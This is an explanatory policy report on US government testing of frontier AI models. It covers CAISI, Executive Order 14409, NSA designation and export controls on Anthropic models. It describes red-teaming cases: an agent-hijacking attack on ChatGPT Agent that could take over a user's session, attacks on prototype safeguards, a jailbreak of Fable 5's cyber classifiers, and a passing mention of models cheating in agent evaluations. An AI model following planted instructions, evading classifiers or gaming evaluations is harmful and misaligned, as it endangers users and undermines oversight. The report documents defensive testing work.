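Developers say they gain expertise from the arrangement. Microsoft already tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI adds technical, scientific and national security knowledge (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Microsoft also argued in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that one-off testing is not enough to advance the science of evaluation.

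By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. If it did all of them after the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. NIST did not list the models or say how many evaluations came before release. An evaluation could be a week of standard benchmarks or months of work by specialists, so the count is poor evidence of how thoroughly CAISI examined any one model.

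### ChatGPT Agent, from access to repair

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the test and is the fullest public account of CAISI's work with a developer.

CAISI's team used early access to learn how OpenAI's system was built. After OpenAI released the product, the team attacked it and found two new conventional software vulnerabilities. The team at first thought these were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections.

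They then combined the two flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack got past the protections about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. The team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

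This is good evidence that CAISI's staff can find serious flaws that a leading developer has missed. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, because early access only helped the staff prepare, and the flaws were in a product people were already using. The exercise also did not measure the underlying model's own ability to attack, which later became the urgent question because of Mythos Preview.

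CAISI's own account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is much shorter. It mentions "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the two companies' blogs for details. The public therefore knows about these flaws because OpenAI chose to describe them after fixing them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave the two institutes access at various stages of a model's development. OpenAI concluded from its work with UK AISI on biological misuse that continuing collaboration of this kind can yield more than one-off evaluations before release. From May 2025 the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models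 and stopped its systems from banning their accounts. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers.

### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI's staff know machine learning and cybersecurity, but they need other specialists to help judge some dangers. If a model gives a fluent answer about a chemical weapon, for instance, a weapons specialist has to judge whether it would help anyone build one. Some of these specialists work with classified information in other departments.

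CAISI brings together experts from across the government in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). They regularly give feedback on evaluations, and evaluators from other agencies may also take part in the tests. CAISI's partners include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

TRAINS gives CAISI, a small standards office, expertise that it couldn't afford to hire. Because of TRAINS, a developer who shares a model with CAISI may also be sharing it with people from several security agencies. CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations, while the NSA applies the classified cyber threshold.

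### Ten million dollars a year

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The news agency calls the US centre tiny and reports that people have been leaving. It is not publicly clear how many staff the centre now has or how much computing power it can use.

When CAISI announced the May agreements, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. She thought the agreements might help by bringing in more resources. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, said similarly in the announcement that the agreements "help us scale our work in the public interest". NIST gave no figures for what the developers would contribute.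 Any such help would also make CAISI more dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

The staff shortage is probably the more serious of the two for cyber tests. At the median cost UK AISI reported, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range would cost about $2,000. Even CAISI could easily afford that, but building the range took five months. Computing costs add up over hundreds of tasks and many models, however, and may be one reason for CAISI's lower token limits, though those could also be a design choice.

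Testing agents takes even longer because testers have to read through what an agent did as well as check the result. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. CAISI has published research on models that cheat in agent evaluations.

### What CAISI cannot do

CAISI can't compel a developer to provide a model. NIST calls the agreements voluntary, and a developer that has cooperated before can decline the next time. In September 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, although it had previously given the institute deep access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testers can still find problems later, but they miss the period when the developer can change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic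 did not withhold the model from CAISI, but CAISI's access depends on the same kind of consent.

CAISI also cannot block a release. It can report its findings to the developer and other parts of the government, but the developer decides what to do. This worked well for ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix flaws that endangered its own customers. If CAISI found instead that a model was too good at attacking other people's systems, the remedy might be a delay or a restricted release, which could cost the developer a lot of money. The ChatGPT Agent case provides little evidence of how a company would respond to such a finding.

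It is unknown whether CAISI could publish a result against a developer's wishes. It has published results on an American model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that in December 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested o1 before release and published an overview and a technical report. CAISI's published evaluations in 2026 included those of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and American models appeared in them mainly for comparison.

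Even that work seems to have slowed. CAISI released its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped making its safety reports public. By November the Associated Press was reporting that it had stopped publishing its research. This is slightly overstated, because NIST has listed new guidance from the centre since the name change, on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of models. Such guidance helps developers but doesn't describe any particular model's capabilities.

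OpenAI, one of the companies whose models are being tested, wants a stronger CAISI. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, complained in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the government was testing models before it had finished the framework for doing so, and asked for a consistent and repeatable process. He wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models and states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI has an interest in this arrangement, since one federal tester would be easier to deal with than several state ones. But his complaint about the process is credible, because OpenAI was going through it at the time.

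### Who runs it?

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, left after four days, and Axios reported that he had been pushed out. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head as well. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

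Control of the centre has been shifting towards the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, Associated Press reported a more limited change, citing two former officials who said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither makes clear how far the formal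 move has gone.

Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. A better-funded centre could run more tests and still be less free to report unwelcome results. Outsiders would struggle to notice such interference while the centre publishes so little about American models.

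## What does the US executive order of June 2026 ask of developers?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers of models that are unusually good at cyberattacks to let officials examine those models early, and to work with officials to choose the first outside organisations to receive them. The NSA decides which models qualify. This review is in addition to CAISI's testing, which takes place under agreements that CAISI negotiated with individual developers.

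The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not oblige developers to cooperate. It consists almost entirely of instructions to agencies, which had 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for cooperation. Most of the terms that matter to developers are in that framework, which the White House finished in August but has not published.

### From 90 days to 30

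The administration first considered tougher versions of the order. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan in early May that would have required the Pentagon to test AI models used by federal, state and local governments. An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

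The draft order that reached Trump gave the government 90 days with each model. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* recounts that he planned to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours before the ceremony, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

The signed order allows 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this the most significant change and a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the earlier text, declared victory. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post in which he called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their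 releases.

### Designation by the NSA

Section 3(a) required the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA to build a classified benchmark of cyber capability and set a threshold on it. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, advises on building the benchmark, but the director doesn't have to consult it when deciding whether a model is covered.

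The phrase "such a determination" could mean either setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the NSA director to be responsible for both.

The order doesn't list the factors that determine whether a model qualifies, but it specifies that they concern cyber capability. A model that was very good at helping to design biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wants the government to include such dangers (Rosen and O’Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*).

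Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored. It can ask, because the first part of section 3(b) lets companies consult the government about a model still in development.

Designation under the order identifies the models that the government would like to examine, without imposing any fine or restriction. CISA may also help other agencies, local authorities and critical infrastructure operators obtain these models for their own defence.

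### Thirty days before what?

After designation, a developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead. Breaking Defense wrote of access "for 30 days prior to publication", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also left out the partners.

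Partners can get access to a model months before the public does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April and released Fable 5, its first public model of that class, on 9 June. If the order had applied then, the government's 30 days could have begun on 8 March and would have ended when the partners got Mythos Preview, nine weeks before Fable 5's release.

"Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would satisfy the order unless the unpublished framework sets a minimum. The text also does not cover a developer that skips the partners and sells its model to everyone at once.

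A month is long enough to run existing tests. Twelve attempts at UK AISI's Zero Energy range, at GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours each, would take about three weeks in sequence or a few days in parallel. But a month is too short to build a new range. Bearman notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. He also wants the framework to set out what a developer should do about a bad result before passing the model on. The order does not specify this.

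Sacks's argument about speed is somewhat persuasive. Because developers can decline, a longer wait would probably have led more of them to decline, and reviewing every leading model for a month would be more useful than reviewing a few for three months. But this benefit depends on developers granting the full month, and outsiders can't tell whether they do.

### The limits of section 3(c)

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can't use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but section 5 preserves whatever powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic later in June. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) goes too far in describing section 3(c) as an explicit prohibition.

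Trump gave up little by including the clause that rules out a compulsory permit. A writer for Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute. The order invokes no such statute, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to impose one.

Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The framework is supposed to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but if an official leaked a model, its developer could not sue for breach of the order and would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

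### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also asks AI companies to help with the software flaws their models find. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches.

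A clearinghouse could ease the backlog of unverified and unpatched flaws that Glasswing exposed, because companies that run similar models on the same program will often find the same flaws. Without coordination, a maintainer might get five reports of one flaw and have to investigate each. The clearinghouse could check the flaw once, combine the reports and tell the maintainer how urgent it is.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year, so money may be a problem. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and threats could attract attackers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that litigants could later subpoena the vulnerability data, and advises participating companies to confirm that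 a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects what they exchange.

On 10 June, CISA acted on a related instruction by issuing a directive that requires civilian federal agencies to stop relying mainly on fixed severity scores when deciding which flaws to fix first. The directive binds those agencies and places no duty on AI developers.

The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS doubts that access alone will help much at a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team. Such places also need people who can install the tools, and the tools have to fit their existing work.

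### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the finished version with companies on 4 August.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Meta and Nvidia among the other companies that met officials, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. The White House announced no agreements. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, counts all six companies as participants, but attending a meeting doesn't commit a company to submitting a model.

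Three people familiar with the discussions told reporters that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that only companies in the process would see the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework is unclassified, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, although the benchmark and the threshold are classified. A White House official responded that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

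People familiar with the matter told Politico that the reviews would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software, according to Semafor. Officials discussed open-source models at the August meetings, but it isn't known what they decided.

It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The answer matters to the EU because its AI Office lacked full early access to Mythos Preview, but the EU declined to comment to Axios. The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to Watson and Rinaldi in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, raised the possibility that the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments at all.

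### Reviews since August

As of early December 2026, no designation or completed review under the order appears to be public. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate for designation, since OpenAI judged that the model had reached its "critical" threshold for cyber capability, but the NSA's threshold might be higher or lower than OpenAI's. The lack of public announcements is weak evidence that the NSA has reviewed nothing, because the order doesn't require anyone to announce a designation and nondisclosure terms may prevent participants from doing so.

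In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its own model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays. If that is right, the order added a secret review and reduced what the public learns from the unclassified one.

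The closest public example of joint partner selection predates the framework. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* also lists the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and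 the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, according to *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express, 2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

The force has no announced role in designating models. Executive Order 14409 gives that decision to the NSA director and doesn't mention the Director of National Intelligence. The force's members could still influence how the order works, since Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Bessent's department leads the clearinghouse. US intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’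 On AI*.

Clayton seems unlikely to push for compulsory reviews. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He has rejected pausing the development of more advanced models and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. The Super Intelligence Force's charter calls for action against AI threats, including cyberattacks, without overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

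The US administration's most recent known meeting with developers, on 3 December, was about the White House Accord, a separate arrangement in which companies promise to control their own models. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House's statement about the meeting gave dates for internal controls and audits but no information on reviews under the order.

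On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a similarly named task force. It works with Clayton but targets criminals, fraudsters and foreign states that might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its work is closer to section 4 of the order, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

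### Can a developer really say no?

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected on the day of the signing that the scheme was only partly voluntary, because developers could decline the program but not the label.

He is right about the text, although the label does little by itself. But a federal buyer or an export-control official who learned that a model was covered might treat it as dangerous, and the order gives the model's developer no way to appeal.

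In practice, the NSA also can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have. A developer that refused access could probably delay designation until the model went on sale, unless the NSA could get access through CAISI's agreements. Once the model was on sale, the NSA could test the public version, with its safeguards on.

Refusing may be harder in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Ropes & Gray predicts, more mildly, that companies that stay out may face informal pressure and reputational damage once their competitors have joined. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 supports both views, since the company let the government vet the model's first customers when it had no framework to follow. But this also means the administration could apply such pressure without the framework,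 so the case doesn't show how much pressure the order added.

Officials could also pressure developers through the choice of trusted partners, for which the order sets no criteria. Before the order, developers could choose these partners themselves. On the day Trump signed it, Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government role in these choices could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

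The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on the functions an organisation performs. This seems a sensible fix because it would let a bank or power company see whether it qualified without revealing anything about the NSA's tests to attackers.

### What the secrecy protects

Developers can't see the threshold, so they can't contest it. The public didn't get to comment on the criteria either, as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public won't learn the reasoning behind any result.

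Hickok accepts that classifying the benchmark has a defensive purpose, because adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also protects the benchmark from contamination.

A commentary in Semafor gives a different reason for keeping the process private. It compares AI testing to aviation in the 1920s and argues that the government has little to keep secret yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. According to the commentary, the reviews mainly give officials a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway.

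These are good reasons to hide the test questions, and perhaps the threshold, but not the framework. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long officials keep a model, who may use it or how officials choose partners.

Testing is still immature, which is, if anything, a reason for more outside checks. AISI disclosed the configuration error in its Zero Energy range, so readers could allow for it. If the NSA made a similar mistake, a developer might receive the wrong designation and nobody outside the government could notice.

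The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while keeping the benchmark secret. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and suitable technical staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. However, the assessment would take extra time, and these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

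### Models outside the framework

The Congressional Research Service identified two ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models. Developers could decline to take part, or the government could define covered models too narrowly. Joe O'Brien of IAPS adds that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and may never release some of them. The government's 30-day period comes before a planned release to partners, so it never begins for a model that stays inside the company. O'Brien wants the NSA to benchmark such models regardless of their developers' plans for them.

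Foreign models are also outside the framework, if Politico's sources are right. CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models only once they are public, and making the framework compulsory for US developers wouldn't change that. Reviewing US models still gives the earliest warning, because they have generally reached each new level of cyber capability first. The best open-weight models are an estimated 4 to 6 months behind, so defenders would have about that long to act on the warning.

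### The NSA's own interest

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems to collect intelligence, so it may want to use the capabilities it examines. Hickok objects to having an intelligence agency assess commercial models, and to giving it a say in who else gets early access. Ropes & Gray thinks foreign developers may hesitate to hand models to an American signals-intelligence agency, and that their governments may raise security concerns.

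The administration openly wants these models for its own use. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

The order has no rule for flaws that officials find during a review, so any rule would have to come from the framework or from existing government policy. If NSA staff used a model to find a zero-day in a widely used router during the 30 days, the agency should help get the flaw patched because it is a member of the clearinghouse, but it might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it to collect intelligence.

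The case for involving the NSA is mainly practical. The agency knows far more about real attacks than CAISI does, and it can compare a model's exploits with secret ones that CAISI's staff may never see. There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused a model it received for review. The order also calls for limits on how the government uses these models, so the framework may already forbid the NSA from using them for espionage. If it does, the White House could answer much of the objection to the agency's role by publishing that clause.

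## Can the US government stop a release?

No US law gives the government a general power to block an AI model, but in June 2026 its actions led two companies to withdraw or hold back models. Three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 launched, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The department relied on a disputed reading of export law that no court has tested. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because White House officials asked it to, although they issued no legal order.

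### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before, alongside UK AISI and private testers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

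The two sides disagree about what happened next. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company refused. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official also blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

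On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off all customers' access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

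The letter restricted only foreign nationals, so Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. A developer that had already verified its customers' nationality might have been able to keep selling to Americans. Even that would have been difficult, because many people use a model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that foreign staff could be using Fable 5 through an internal tool that automatically sent their requests to the model.

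Lutnick said he was concerned that foreign military intelligence services might get hold of the models, according to Freifeld's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 26 June he partly relented in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The approved organisations included major US companies and government agencies, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted.

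The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted Fable 5's classifiers. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

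This is good evidence that the demonstration took no unusual skill, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because success on an easy target doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done with a hard one. The main dispute is whether the same method could have unlocked the advanced exploit-building that Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic says it could not, and that the method unlocked only routine defensive work, which Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Amazon's report doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check either description.

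Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own evaluator, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI rated the safeguards more highly than the department did, since the department had treated them as inadequate.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), when asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handled assessments. His answer did not make clear whether CAISI had assessed the jailbreak before 12 June.

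The flaw Amazon demonstrated looks minor on the public evidence, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. That is a fair objection, but the government could reply that a minor flaw matters more when the model is the best available at writing exploits.

### The terms of the settlement

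Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Lutnick set out the other terms in a letter on 30 June. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose export controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these voluntary commitments.

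Anthropic also publicly committed to giving government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, assigning staff to help them, and providing computing power for government research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, because developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which ones justified urgent action.

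The draft scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to do to use it, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same tasks without it. A government with different evidence could reach a different score on the same scale, but the two sides would at least know what they disagreed about.

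### From a statute to a letter

Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

Writing a new rule takes time, so BIS can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and the letter is normally confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and that public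 restrictions often follow.

Export rules can also apply inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer on a temporary visa reads a company's controlled source code in its San Francisco office, that is a deemed export to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

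Lutnick combined these tools. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in his letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the US code on export controls, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

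The second ground is a poor fit for a ban on all foreigners, because the regulation concerns a defined set of countries. The letter covered a Canadian office worker as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. The government's best defence is probably the practical one that an intelligence officer can open an account from Canada, and Anthropic couldn't tell that officer from an ordinary Canadian user. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that using this provision to cover every foreign person was unprecedented.

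The first ground raises a procedural question. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that an is-informed letter didn't need one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications, so granting Anthropic a licence would have involved more agencies than imposing the requirement did.

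### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 on servers and sends users only the model's answers. The letter was lawful only if this arrangement exports something Commerce can control, and three things might qualify.

The model's weights are the clearest case, because sending them abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology. Weights are the billions of numbers that make the model work, and someone else who had them could run a copy. But Fable 5's users never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that controlling the weights alone would therefore affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

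The model's answers might also be subject to export controls. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a working exploit might qualify. Commerce could therefore make a plausible case for controlling certain answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not name any controlled items that Fable 5's answers would help someone build.

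Commerce's remaining option is to argue that access itself is an export, but its own past guidance goes against this. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security said that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no software or technology. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that potential access to technology does not alone count as releasing it.

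Commerce might respond that a user can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes work out the original source code from it. The comparison seems sound, but distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering, and a court might consider that relevant.

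Anthropic could also have invoked an exception for published software. That defence would look weak unless Commerce claimed that answering a prompt releases the model, since Anthropic had published only access to Fable 5 and not the model itself. If Commerce did make that claim, it would find it harder to deny that offering those answers to everyone makes the model public.

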